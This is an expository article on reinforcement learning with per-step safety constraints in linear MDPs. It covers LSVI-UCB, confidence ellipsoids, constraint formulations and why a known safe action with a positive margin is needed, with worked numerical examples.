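# Per-step safety constraints in reinforcement learning with linear function approximation and known safe actions

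## Background: learning with linear features, confidence sets and optimism

In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner finds out how to act well in an unknown environment by acting in it and observing the rewards. A per-step safety constraint requires every action, including the first, to have an expected cost no higher than a known threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) presents its algorithm for this problem as the safe version of LSVI-UCB, an earlier method without constraints. LSVI-UCB combines a least-squares fit, a confidence set around the fit and a rule that favours actions with uncertain value. The safe algorithms reuse all three parts.

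### Episodes, policies, values and regret

The environment is an episodic Markov decision process (MDP) with H steps per episode. At step h the learner observes a state s, picks an action a and receives a reward r_h(s,a) between 0 and 1. The environment then draws the next state s′ from a distribution P_h(·|s,a) that does not depend on earlier states or actions. After step H a new episode begins from an initial state that an adversary may pick. Over K episodes the learner takes T = KH actions. The learner knows the state and action spaces but not the rewards or transition probabilities.

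A policy π is a rule that assigns an action π(s,h) to every state and step. Its value V_h^π(s) is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode, starting in s and following π. The action-value Q_h^π(s,a) is the same quantity when the learner first takes action a and follows π only afterwards. Write P_hV(s,a) for the expected value of V at the next state. The Bellman equation then links one step to the next:

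Q_h^π(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + P_hV_{h+1}^π(s,a), with V_h^π(s) = Q_h^π(s, π(s,h)) and V_{H+1}^π = 0.

The best policy has values V_h^⋆ and Q_h^⋆, which satisfy the same equation with V_h^⋆(s) = max_a Q_h^⋆(s,a). A learner that knew Q^⋆ could act optimally by taking the action with the largest Q_h^⋆ in each state, so it is enough to estimate Q^⋆, working backward from the last step.

Regret measures what the learner loses while it is still learning. If π_k is its policy in episode k and s_1^k the initial state, then

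Regret(K) = Σ_k [V_1^⋆(s_1^k) − V_1^{π_k}(s_1^k)].

Regret of order √K means that the average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K. Under a safety constraint, regret is defined the same way, except that V^⋆ is the value of the best policy that satisfies the constraint.

### Linear MDPs

With S states and A actions, a learner can keep a table of estimates. The best achievable regret is then about √(H²SAT), and no algorithm does better without further structure. That is useless when S is astronomically large. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, replace the table with a feature map, a known function φ(s,a) that turns a state and an action into a vector of d numbers. An MDP is linear if, for every step h, there are an unknown vector θ_h and d unknown signed measures μ_h over states such that

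r_h(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_h⟩ and P_h(·|s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(·)⟩.

In the constrained problem, the expected cost has the same form, with another unknown vector. The usual normalisation is ‖φ(s,a)‖ ≤ 1, ‖θ_h‖ ≤ √d and ‖μ_h(S)‖ ≤ √d, where S is now the whole state space.

The condition on transitions is easiest to picture when the entries of φ(s,a) are nonnegative and sum to one. The next-state distribution is then a mixture of d unknown distributions, and the entries of φ(s,a) are the known weights. The tabular setting is also a special case, in which every state-action pair has its own coordinate and d = SA.

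Linearity of Q takes one line. Insert the two formulas into the Bellman equation:

Q_h^π(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ_h⟩ + ∫ V_{h+1}^π(s′) ⟨φ(s,a), dμ_h(s′)⟩ = ⟨φ(s,a), w_h^π⟩, where w_h^π = θ_h + ∫ V_{h+1}^π dμ_h.

Integrating V_{h+1}^π against μ_h gives d numbers, however complicated V_{h+1}^π is as a function of the state, and the policy need not be linear. The same argument shows that P_hV is linear in φ for every bounded function V, whether or not V is the value of a policy. The algorithm below depends on this because it uses its own estimates of V, which are not linear.

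Jin and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption, but show that it is hard to avoid if the Bellman update must map linear functions to linear functions for every policy. If the true rewards and transitions deviate from linearity by at most ζ, their algorithm, with a suitably enlarged bonus, has additional regret of order ζdHT. This term grows linearly with T, so the guarantee is informative only when ζ is small.

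### Least squares and the confidence ellipsoid

Suppose the learner has taken actions with features x_1, …, x_n and observed y_i = ⟨x_i, θ⟩ + η_i, where θ is unknown and η_i is zero-mean noise. Regularised least squares chooses the vector that minimises the squared prediction errors plus λ times its own squared length. The solution is

θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ_i x_i y_i, with Λ = λI + Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ.

The Gram matrix Λ measures how much data the learner has in each direction of feature space. Substituting the model for y_i gives the exact error θ̂ − θ = Λ⁻¹(Σ_i x_i η_i − λθ). The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate, {v : ‖v − θ̂‖_Λ ≤ β}, where ‖v‖_Λ means √(vᵀΛv).

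How large must β be? Formulas for independent data do not apply, because the learner picks each action after seeing the earlier noise. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, settled this case. If the noise has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all n at once,

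‖Σ_i x_i η_i‖²_{Λ⁻¹} ≤ 2R² log(√(det Λ / det λI) / δ).

For each fixed direction, their proof builds an exponential of the accumulated noise, and this exponential has mean at most one. Averaging it over a Gaussian choice of direction produces the determinants, and Markov's inequality then gives the bound at a single time. Applying that bound at the first moment of failure extends it to the whole run. Combined with the formula for the error, this shows that β = R√(2 log(√(det Λ / det λI)/δ)) + √λ‖θ‖ is large enough, and this β grows only like √(d log n).

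If the true parameter lies in the ellipsoid, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the prediction ⟨x, θ̂⟩ for an action with feature x is off by at most β‖x‖_{Λ⁻¹}. The factor ‖x‖_{Λ⁻¹} is the uncertainty of that action.

Take two dimensions and λ = 1, and let the learner play the action (1,0) a hundred times and nothing else. The Gram matrix is then diagonal with entries 101 and 1. The diagonal action x = (1,1)/√2 has

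‖x‖²_{Λ⁻¹} = ½(1/101 + 1) = 51/101 ≈ 0.505,

so its uncertainty is about 0.71. A hundred observations have barely helped, since half of the action's squared length lies in a direction without data. Jin and colleagues read 1/‖x‖²_{Λ⁻¹} as the effective number of samples along x, which here is about 2, counting the regulariser as one play in every direction. A single play of the diagonal action does much more:

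| Action | Uncertainty after 100 plays of (1,0) | Effective samples | Uncertainty after one further play, of the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.0995 | 101 | 0.0993 |
| (1,1)/√2 | 0.711 | 1.98 | 0.579 |
| (0,1) | 1.000 | 1 | 0.817 |

The last row shows why linear models suit cautious exploration. The learner has become less uncertain about the action (0,1) without ever taking it.

### Optimism and the elliptical potential lemma

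Consider the case H = 1, known as a linear bandit, in which the learner picks an action, sees a noisy reward and starts again. Let it always choose the action with the largest upper confidence bound ⟨x, θ̂⟩ + β‖x‖_{Λ⁻¹}. As long as θ lies in the ellipsoid, the bound of the best action x^⋆ is at least that action's true reward, and the bound of the chosen action x_t is at least as large again. Hence

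⟨x^⋆, θ⟩ ≤ ⟨x_t, θ̂⟩ + β‖x_t‖_{Λ⁻¹} ≤ ⟨x_t, θ⟩ + 2β‖x_t‖_{Λ⁻¹}.

The loss in a round is therefore at most the width of the confidence interval for the action played, which extends β‖x_t‖_{Λ⁻¹} to either side of the prediction. Optimism means that the learner's value estimates are at least the value of the best permitted policy. It ensures that a large loss can occur only where uncertainty is large, and there the mistake also yields information.

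What remains is to bound the sum of the uncertainties, and for this there is the elliptical potential lemma, which *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) still lists as a standard tool for linear bandits. Playing x multiplies the determinant of Λ by exactly 1 + ‖x‖²_{Λ⁻¹}. In the example, the diagonal play raised the determinant from 101 to 152, while another play of (1,0) would have raised it only to 102. With features of length at most one, no eigenvalue of Λ exceeds λ + T after T plays, so the determinant cannot exceed (λ + T)^d. Since z ≤ 2 log(1 + z) for z between 0 and 1, it follows for λ ≥ 1 that

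Σ_t ‖x_t‖²_{Λ_{t−1}⁻¹} ≤ 2 log(det Λ_T / det Λ_0) ≤ 2d log(1 + T/λ),

where Λ_t is the Gram matrix after t plays.

For d = 2, λ = 1 and T = 10,000, the right-hand side is about 37, so at most 147 of the 10,000 rounds can have an uncertainty above one half, whichever actions the learner chooses. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the uncertainties themselves sum to at most √(2dT log(1 + T/λ)). Multiplying by β, which is of order √d, gives regret of order d√T up to logarithmic factors.

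### LSVI-UCB

Jin and colleagues carried this scheme over to H steps. Their algorithm, Least-Squares Value Iteration with Upper Confidence Bounds, does the following in episode k:

1. Set Q_{H+1} = 0 and go backward through the steps h = H, …, 1.
2. At step h, form the Gram matrix Λ_h from the k − 1 features φ_h^i of the actions taken at that step in earlier episodes i. Regress on the targets r_h^i + max_a Q_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i, a), the reward observed plus the estimated value of the state that came next. This gives w_h = Λ_h⁻¹ Σ_i φ_h^i · (target i).
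3. Set Q_h(s,a) = min{⟨φ(s,a), w_h⟩ + β‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ_h⁻¹}, H}. The second term is the bonus.
4. Go forward through the episode, taking in each state the action with the largest Q_h, and store what happens.

The backward pass applies the Bellman equation, with a regression in place of the unknown expectation. The running time, of order d²AKT, does not depend on the number of states. Jin and colleagues proved that, with λ = 1 and β = c·dH√ι, the regret is at most of order √(d³H³Tι²) with probability at least 1 − p, where ι = log(2dT/p) and c is a constant. Since T = KH, this is √(d³H⁴K) up to logarithmic factors. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) presents the theorem with the same parameters.

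The proof begins with an error formula. Let V_h^k(s) = max_a Q_h^k(s,a) be the value estimate in episode k. For every policy π,

⟨φ(s,a), w_h^k⟩ − Q_h^π(s,a) = P_h(V_{h+1}^k − V_{h+1}^π)(s,a) + an error of at most β‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ_h⁻¹}.

Optimism follows by backward induction. Both values are zero beyond step H, so at step H the bonus covers the whole error and Q_H^k ≥ Q_H^⋆. Now suppose that V_{h+1}^k ≥ V_{h+1}^⋆, and let π be the best policy. Then the first term on the right is nonnegative and the bonus covers the second, so Q_h^k ≥ Q_h^⋆. Taking the maximum over actions on both sides gives V_h^k ≥ V_h^⋆, completing the induction step. This last inequality requires both maxima to be over the same set of actions, which is not the case when the learner is restricted to actions it can certify as safe.

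Because of optimism, the regret in episode k is at most V_1^k(s_1^k) − V_1^{π_k}(s_1^k), the gap between the learner's estimate and its policy's true value. The error formula bounds this gap at step h by the gap at step h + 1, plus a zero-mean fluctuation, plus 2β‖φ_h^k‖_{Λ_h⁻¹}. Errors therefore add across steps instead of multiplying, whereas a naive transfer of bandit algorithms gives regret exponential in H. Over all steps and episodes, the fluctuations contribute at most about H√T. The elliptical potential lemma, applied at each of the H steps, bounds the sum of uncertainties by H√(2dKι). Multiplying by β, which is of order dH, gives dH · H√(dK) = √(d³H⁴K).

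### Covering numbers

This argument still has a gap, and closing it makes β of order dH instead of the H√d that the bandit analysis would suggest. The regression noise is V_{h+1}^k(s_{h+1}^i) − P_hV_{h+1}^k(s_h^i, a_h^i). For a function V fixed in advance, this noise has mean zero and the bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applies. But the learner computed V_{h+1}^k from past data, which depend on the same states s_{h+1}^i at which it now evaluates the function. The proof therefore needs a bound that holds simultaneously for every value function the algorithm could produce. There are infinitely many, so one picks a finite list such that every function in the class lies within a distance ε of some member. The length of the shortest such list is the covering number. Making the concentration bound hold for every member at once adds a term with the logarithm of the covering number, and choosing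 a small ε limits the error for functions not on the list. A value function of LSVI-UCB depends on a vector with d entries and a matrix with d² entries, so the logarithm is of order d², up to logarithmic factors. It enters β under a square root, which gives a factor of d. The count also uses the fact that if two Q-functions differ by at most ε everywhere, so do their maxima over a fixed set of actions. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, point out that this fails once the set of allowed actions itself depends on the data.

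LSVI-UCB is no longer the best algorithm for the unconstrained problem. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, with regret of order d√(H³K) for large K. This matches a known lower bound up to logarithmic factors and improves on LSVI-UCB by a factor of √(dH). LSVI-UCB++ gives noisier observations less weight in the regression and rarely updates its value estimates, which limits the complexity of the class of value functions. More recent work studies how much regret optimism itself adds when the best action in each state is better than every suboptimal one by at least a margin Δ. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) shows that algorithms with a persistent ellipsoidal bonus can incur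 regret of order d²H³/Δ. Its lower bound for arbitrary algorithms is smaller by a factor of d, up to logarithmic factors, so some of the dependence on dimension may come from the bonus rather than the problem. The safe algorithms of Amani and colleagues and of Roknilamouki and colleagues nevertheless build on the original LSVI-UCB, so their regret should be compared with its rate of √(d³H⁴K).

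## What a per-step safety constraint demands

In the safe problem, action a, taken in state s at step h, has an expected cost c_h(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), γ_h⟩ between 0 and 1, where the vector γ_h is unknown. With τ for the known threshold, the per-step constraint is

c_h(s_h^k, a_h^k) ≤ τ for every step h of every episode k.

The learner never observes c_h(s,a) itself. After each action it receives the cost plus zero-mean noise, and it has to estimate γ_h from these observations by least squares. The actions that satisfy the constraint in a given state form the true safe set,

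A_h^safe(s) = {a : c_h(s,a) ≤ τ},

which the learner does not know. A policy is safe if it picks from this set in every state and at every step.

The requirement goes by several names. Amani and colleagues study it for linear MDPs, as do Roknilamouki and colleagues, who call it an "instantaneous hard constraint". *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) treats the single-step case. In one of its examples, a company sends notifications through its app, where the reward is the customer's engagement and the cost depends on the chance that the customer tires of the messages and opts out. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) places the same threshold on the mean cost of each decision, in environments small enough to represent in a table.

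### One failure probability for the whole run

Unlucky noise can make a costly action look cheap, so the learner can satisfy the constraint only with high probability. Amani and colleagues fix a single number δ for the whole run. Their proof considers the event that the confidence set contains the unknown cost parameter for all states, steps and episodes at once. This event has probability at least 1 − δ, and when it occurs, every action the learner takes is safe. (Their regret bound holds with probability 1 − 2δ, because random fluctuations in the transitions need an allowance of their own.)

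δ applies to the whole run rather than to each action, which makes the guarantee much stronger. Amani and colleagues simulate 10,000 episodes of three steps each with δ = 0.01. Under a guarantee for the whole run, the chance that any of the 30,000 actions is unsafe is at most 1%. If the 1% applied to each action separately, the guarantee would allow 300 unsafe actions on average. The stronger guarantee increases the radius β of the confidence set only slightly, because β depends on δ only through the square root of log(1/δ).

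In the remaining fraction δ of runs, nothing limits the number or the size of the violations. If the algorithm certifies an unsafe action once because of a wrong estimate, it may well certify it again.

### Four requirements that are easily confused

Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning limits a total instead of a single cost. The usual model is the constrained MDP, or CMDP, in which the expected cost of an episode, summed over its steps, must stay within a budget. To compare budgets with per-step limits, set the budget to Hτ. There are then four different things a learner might have to do:

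- **Run-wide budget:** the expected cost per episode, averaged over all episodes of the run, is at most Hτ.
- **Every-episode budget:** the policy of each single episode has an expected total cost of at most Hτ.
- **Averaged per-step limit:** the learner may draw its action at random, and in each state the average cost over that draw is at most τ.
- **Per-step constraint:** each action actually taken has an expected cost of at most τ.

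Suppose that there are two episodes of two steps and that τ = 0.5, so the budget is 1. Four learners incur the following expected costs:

| Learner | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Run-wide budget | Every-episode budget | Averaged per-step limit | Per-step constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2 | met | broken | broken | broken |
| B | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1 | met | met | broken | broken |
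| C | fair coin at each step: 0.2 or 0.7 | the same | met | met | met | broken when the coin picks 0.7 |
| D | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.3 | met | met | met | met |

Learner A incurs a cost of 1.4 in the first episode and offsets it in the second. Learner B stays within the budget in every episode, but its first step always exceeds the per-step threshold. Learner C has an average cost of 0.45 per step and an expected total of 0.9 per episode, but a quarter of its episodes will contain two actions of cost 0.7. Only Learner D never takes an action whose cost is above the threshold. Each requirement in the table implies those to its left but not the one to its right.

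Learner B's behaviour is sometimes desirable. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) call per-step limits potentially overly conservative and give the example of a drone, which can tolerate a burst of high energy use but not an empty battery. They present the first algorithm for linear MDPs that meets the budget in every episode, has regret of order √K and runs in polynomial time. Earlier methods for linear MDPs with budgets broke the constraint in some episodes, and one of the best needed on the order of K^H computation.

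Kitamura and colleagues state the constraint as a minimum for expected total utility, which is equivalent to a maximum for cost. The learner starts with a policy known to exceed the minimum by ξ. Its algorithm then scores actions by an optimistic estimate of reward plus λ times a pessimistic estimate of utility. A larger λ makes the policy more cautious. In each episode the algorithm searches by bisection for a small λ whose policy still meets the minimum under the pessimistic estimate. If even the largest λ allowed does not suffice, it plays the known policy, which happens at most about d³H⁴/ξ² times, up to logarithmic factors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy of every episode meets the budget, and the leading term of the regret is

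H⁴√(d⁵K)/ξ, up to logarithmic factors.

Without the constraint, Kitamura and colleagues' analysis gives H²√(d³K), the rate of LSVI-UCB, so the constraint multiplies the bound by dH²/ξ. They suspect that some of this increase is unavoidable but do not prove it. They also assume, for simplicity, that the learner knows the rewards and utilities and must learn only the transitions.

A cumulative budget is harder to handle than a per-step limit, partly because it applies to a whole policy. Under a per-step limit, a learner can use an action's feature vector to compare it geometrically with an action known to be safe, but a policy in a linear MDP may have no such vector. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) also judge per-step constraints easier to handle than cumulative ones, both in theory and in practice. They add that algorithms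 for cumulative costs usually aim for safety once learning has converged, while those for per-step limits typically guarantee it during training as well.

Papers differ on whether the per-step constraint or the every-episode budget is more general because they consider different thresholds. Kitamura and colleagues call the per-step constraint a special subclass of the every-episode budget, whereas Wachi and colleagues prove in their survey that a budget can be rewritten as a series of per-step limits. In that rewriting, the limit at each step is whatever remains of the budget, so it depends on how much the policy has already used. With one fixed threshold τ, the per-step constraint is strictly more demanding than a budget of Hτ. The survey's per-step limits also apply to averages over the states a policy may reach. The survey places the algorithm of Amani and colleagues in this category,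 but that algorithm meets the stronger requirement of satisfying the limit in each state it visits.

The averaged per-step limit needs care because papers also report "no violation" for it. Amani and colleagues give a second algorithm with this guarantee and acknowledge that the requirement is milder. Suppose τ = 0.5 and the learner knows one action of cost 0.2 but knows nothing about a second action, which could cost as much as 1. If it picks the second action with probability p, the average cost is at most 0.2 + 0.8p, which stays within the threshold for p up to 0.375. If the second action does cost 1, the learner can therefore exceed the threshold in three rounds out of eight on average, from the first round on, without breaking the averaged limit.

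Sometimes a learner can work only with the averaged limit. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that when actions share no features, playing the safe action gives no information about any other. The per-step constraint would then prevent the learner from ever trying anything new, while the averaged limit would let it mix in a new action a little at a time.

### Soft and hard violation

When a learner is allowed to break a constraint sometimes, one has to measure by how much. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, compare two measures. Write [x]₊ for the larger of x and 0, and let g be the excess c_h(s_h^k, a_h^k) − τ at a given step. Then

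soft violation = [Σ_k Σ_h g]₊ and hard violation = Σ_k Σ_h [g]₊.

Soft violation sums the excess over the threshold across all steps, so steps below the threshold offset steps above it. Hard violation sums only the positive excesses. In one example, the excess is −1 in every odd episode and +1 in every even one. After 100 episodes the soft violation is 0, although the learner broke the constraint in half of the episodes. With one step per episode, the hard violation is 50.

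Violation of a per-episode budget can also be measured in two ways. Soft violation lets episodes under the budget offset episodes over it, while hard violation adds up only the excesses. Learner A exceeds the budget by 0.4 in its first episode and stays 0.6 below it in the second, so its soft violation is 0 and its hard violation is 0.4. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) gives a separate algorithm for each measure.

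Even hard violation measures the total excess rather than the number of unsafe actions, so a thousand excesses of 0.001 count as much as a single excess of 1. A bound of order √K also allows the total to keep growing, although the average per episode tends to zero. The per-step constraint requires the hard violation to be exactly zero throughout the run. Wei et al. and Zuo et al. accept a bound that grows with K because their learners start without a known safe action.

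### How permitted risk accumulates

The safety threshold applies to an action's mean cost, so individual observed costs can exceed it even when the learner never violates the constraint. For example, an action whose mean cost is exactly at the threshold counts as safe, but if the noise is symmetric, about half of its observed costs will be above the threshold.

Whether this matters depends on where the noise comes from. If it is measurement error, the mean is the true cost and the constraint limits the right quantity. If the cost is instead 1 when something goes wrong and 0 otherwise, the mean is the probability of that event, and the constraint permits the event as long as its probability is low enough at each step. The company with the app will lose some customers under any threshold above zero, unless it finds messages that never drive anyone away.

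In an environment where the cost of an action is the chance that it leads into a danger state, a limit of τ = 0.1 means that each step must have at least a 0.9 chance of avoiding danger, whatever state the learner is in and whatever happened before. If every action in a 20-step episode is exactly at the limit, the chance of avoiding danger throughout is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, so the chance of entering a danger state at least once is about 88%. Over 1,000 such episodes, a learner with zero hard violation would enter a danger state 2,000 times on average.

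A learner need not reach the safety threshold, but it has a reason to do so when riskier actions earn more reward. It has no such reason when the most rewarding action has a cost below the threshold. In one simulation by Pacchiano and colleagues with a threshold of 0.8, the learner's costs settled below the threshold because an action that was optimal even without the constraint had a cost of less than 0.561.

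The remedy is to derive τ from the acceptable risk over the whole episode. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances. Wachi and colleagues use this to bound the probability of ever entering an unsafe state by the sum of the per-step probabilities. Setting τ = 0.1/20 = 0.005 therefore keeps the risk of a 20-step episode below 10%. The actual risk at that limit is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, so the bound is only slightly conservative. To keep the risk below 10% over all 1,000 episodes, the threshold would have to be 0.1/20,000, or five in a million. The known safe action must then be even safer than that, and the regret bounds of the safe algorithms get worse as the safety margin shrinks.

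Boole's inequality can also greatly overestimate the risk. Suppose a policy has a 5% chance of entering danger at the first step and staying there for all 20 steps, and otherwise never enters danger. The per-step probabilities of danger sum to 1, but the chance of ever being in danger is only 5%. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore constrain the probability that a robot stays safe over its entire trajectory. They note that a suitable limit on cumulative cost can imply this condition but is not equivalent to it.

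δ and τ stand for different risks. The learner's guarantee fails with probability δ, which the proof already totals over the whole run. When the guarantee holds, each action may still carry a risk of up to τ, and whoever sets that threshold has to add up the risk across all the steps.

### An unconstrained problem with unknown action sets

The per-step constraint has one great mathematical convenience. Whether an action is permitted depends only on the action, the state and the step. It does not depend on earlier costs or on what the policy would do in other states. A safe policy is therefore any combination of choices from the true safe sets, one for each state and step. If every state has at least one safe action, no permitted choice can lead into a state where the learner has none left. The Bellman equation for the best safe policy then differs from the ordinary one only in the set over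 which it takes the maximum:

V_h^⋆(s) = max over a in A_h^safe(s) of Q_h^⋆(s,a).

Amani and colleagues observe that this is the equation of an unconstrained MDP in which each state has its own, smaller action set. One can solve it backward from the last step, and some deterministic policy is optimal.

Under a budget, the steps cannot be optimised separately, because whether Learner B may incur a cost of 0.8 at the first step depends on the cost it plans to incur at the second. Randomising may also help. Suppose there is one step, τ = 0.5, and two actions, one with cost 0 and reward 0 and the other with cost 1 and reward 1. Under the budget or the averaged limit, the best policy chooses each action with probability 0.5 and has an expected reward of 0.5. Under the per-step constraint, only the zero-cost action is permitted, so the best policy has a reward of 0. Since regret compares the learner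 with the best policy that satisfies the constraint, equal regret under two different requirements need not mean equal reward.

The equivalence also fails when a low-cost action can lead to a state with no safe action. In that case, Zuo and colleagues count an action as safe only if every state it can lead to is also safe.

If the learner knew the true safe sets, it could run LSVI-UCB on them with the same analysis. Amani and colleagues simulated this case, and LSVI-UCB with knowledge of the cost parameter collected more reward than their own algorithm, which has to learn the parameter. The difficulty of the safe problem therefore comes entirely from not knowing the sets. The learner can learn about them only by acting, and even its first action must be safe, so it needs to know one member of each set before it has any data.

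## The known safe action and its margin

Amani and colleagues assume that the learner receives one safe action for every state before the first episode. In their exact form of the assumption, the learner knows, for every state s, an action a₀(s) and its expected cost at each step,

τ_h(s) = ⟨φ(s,a₀(s)), γ_h⟩, with τ_h(s) < τ for every h.

The action depends only on the state, so the same a₀(s) must be safe at every step, although its cost may change between steps. The safety margin, which Pacchiano and colleagues call the safety gap, is τ − τ_h(s). If τ = 0.5 and the safe action costs 0.2, the margin is 0.3.

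The learner is given a safe action and its cost, which is assumed to be strictly below the threshold. There is a very strong case for providing a safe action, and a nearly as strong one for requiring a strictly positive margin. Knowing the exact cost is mostly a convenience.

### Why the first action needs a certificate

The argument for a known safe action has three premises:

1. The constraint applies to the very first action, which must be safe with probability at least 1 − δ.
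2. Before that action the learner has observed no costs, so it chooses in the same way whatever the true cost parameter is.
3. For each action, some cost parameter consistent with the learner's prior knowledge makes that action unsafe.

A learner might have two actions, one with cost 0.2 and the other with cost 0.8, without knowing which is which. The safety threshold is 0.5. If the learner picks the first action with probability p, it violates the constraint with probability 1 − p when the first action is safe and p when the second is safe. One of these probabilities is at least 0.5, so no learner can guarantee safety with a failure probability δ below 0.5. If only one of a hundred actions is safe, the failure probability is at least 0.99 in some environment.

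The first premise is part of the problem and the second is true by definition, so only prior knowledge that makes the third false can help. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) shows that a known bound S on the norm of the unknown parameter can replace knowledge of a specific safe action. The paper studies the single-step problem with a minimum on expected reward instead of a maximum on cost. Under this bound, an action with feature x has an expected reward of at least −S‖x‖ whatever the parameter is. In the cost version, the expected cost is therefore at most S‖x‖, so any action with S‖x‖ < τ is safe, and an action whose feature is the zero vector is always safe.

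This approach fails in a linear MDP. The probabilities of all next states sum to one, so every feature vector satisfies ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(S)⟩ = 1, where S is the state space. Roknilamouki and colleagues use this fact to place all features on a hyperplane that does not pass through the origin. The same fact makes γ_h = μ_h(S) an admissible cost parameter, because it obeys the usual length bound of √d and gives every action a cost of exactly 1. The standard bounds therefore cannot certify any action as safe when τ is below 1, and evidence that an action is safe has to come from outside the model.

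Amani and colleagues make this argument briefly, and Pacchiano and colleagues call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" for the same reason. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (2023), which studies how to find the best safe action rather than how to collect reward, also requires some knowledge of each action's risk at the start. Roknilamouki and colleagues instead cite a theorem from *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* by Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023). The theorem concerns the size of the margin, giving a lower bound on the regret of safe algorithms that grows as the margin shrinks. Shi and colleagues argue for the need for a known safe action in a separate remark, noting that without a known safe starting point the learner cannot avoid unsafe states and actions in the first episode.

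### Why the margin must be positive

A learner that knows a safe action can play it forever without violating the constraint. To do better, it has to try other actions, which requires the safe action to satisfy the constraint with some slack.

Suppose there is one state and one step, τ = 0.5, and the known safe action has cost 0.5 and reward 0. A second action has reward 1, and its cost is 0.4 in one environment and 0.6 in another. The learner can also blend the two by taking an action whose feature vector lies any fraction α of the way from the safe action's feature vector to the second action's.

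In the higher-cost environment, every blend has cost 0.5 + 0.1α, above the threshold, so a safe learner must play the known action in all K rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. While it does so, it sees the same data in both environments. It therefore also plays the known action throughout in the lower-cost environment with probability at least 1 − δ, although the second action is safe there and earns 1 more per round. Its expected regret there is at least (1 − δ)K.

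Now let the known action cost 0.2. The arithmetic is then the same as for the random draw under the averaged limit, so any blend with α up to 0.375 is certain to be safe. The learner can take such a blend at once, and each observation tells it something about the second action. In general, if M is the highest plausible cost of the second action and M exceeds τ, the fraction that the learner can certify is

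α = (τ − τ_h(s)) / (M − τ_h(s)).

This formula appears in the proof by Amani and colleagues. As data accumulate, M falls towards the true cost and α rises. If the margin is zero, the numerator is zero, and playing only the safe action does not lower M.

A small margin slows learning at first. If the known action costs 0.45, the margin is 0.05 and the first blend can move only 0.05/0.55 ≈ 0.09 of the way toward the second action. The second action's cost is then multiplied by 0.09 instead of 0.375 in each observation, while the noise is unchanged. At these initial fractions, the learner needs about 17 times as many observations to estimate that cost equally well. Khezeli and Bitar describe the margin as an "exploration budget" that is available at every stage.

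A positive margin is less strictly necessary than a known safe action. The cost parameter γ_h is the same in all states, so the learner can use data from a state with a positive margin to certify actions in a state without one. If the learner has no other source of information, as in the example, a zero margin prevents it from certifying any other action.

### When the cost of the safe action is unknown

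The learner does not need to know the safe action's exact cost. Khezeli and Bitar assume only a known bound on the value of their baseline action and measure the margin from that bound. A loose bound is therefore still safe, but it understates the margin.

Amani and colleagues also consider a learner that knows a₀(s) but has no information about its cost except that it is below τ. The learner first plays a₀(s) repeatedly and averages the observed costs. After n plays in state s at step h, the average τ̂ is within 2√(log K/n) of the true cost, for all n up to K at once, with probability at least 1 − 2/K. The learner stops at the first n for which

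τ̂ + 6√(log K/n) ≤ τ.

Both bounds on the stopping time follow from the error of the average. When the rule stops, the true cost is at most τ̂ + 2√(log K/n), so the margin is at least 4√(log K/n), which means n ≥ 16 log K/margin². Also, the left-hand side of the rule is never more than τ_h(s) + 8√(log K/n), so the rule stops by the time n reaches 64 log K/margin². The learner then uses 4√(log K/n) as its estimate of the margin, which is between half the true margin and the full margin.

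For example, let τ = 0.5 and K = 10,000, let the true cost be 0.2, and suppose for simplicity that the average always equals the true cost. After 1,000 plays the left-hand side is 0.2 + 0.58 = 0.78, so the learner continues. It stops after 3,685 plays, when the added term has fallen to 0.3, and estimates the margin as 0.2, although the true margin is 0.3.

| Margin | Episodes | Fewest plays before stopping | Most plays before stopping |
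|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10,000 | 1,638 | 6,550 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 58,947 | 235,785 |
| 0.3 | 1,000,000 | 2,457 | 9,825 |
| 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 88,420 | 353,678 |

A margin six times smaller takes 36 times as many plays. Each step occurs only once per episode, so with 10,000 episodes the learner never finishes if the margin is 0.05, or anything below about 0.12. These play counts assume noise with a standard deviation of about 1, and they scale with the square of the standard deviation. Costs that are always 0 or 1 have a standard deviation of at most one half, which divides the counts by four, but a margin of 0.05 would still take at least 14,737 plays.

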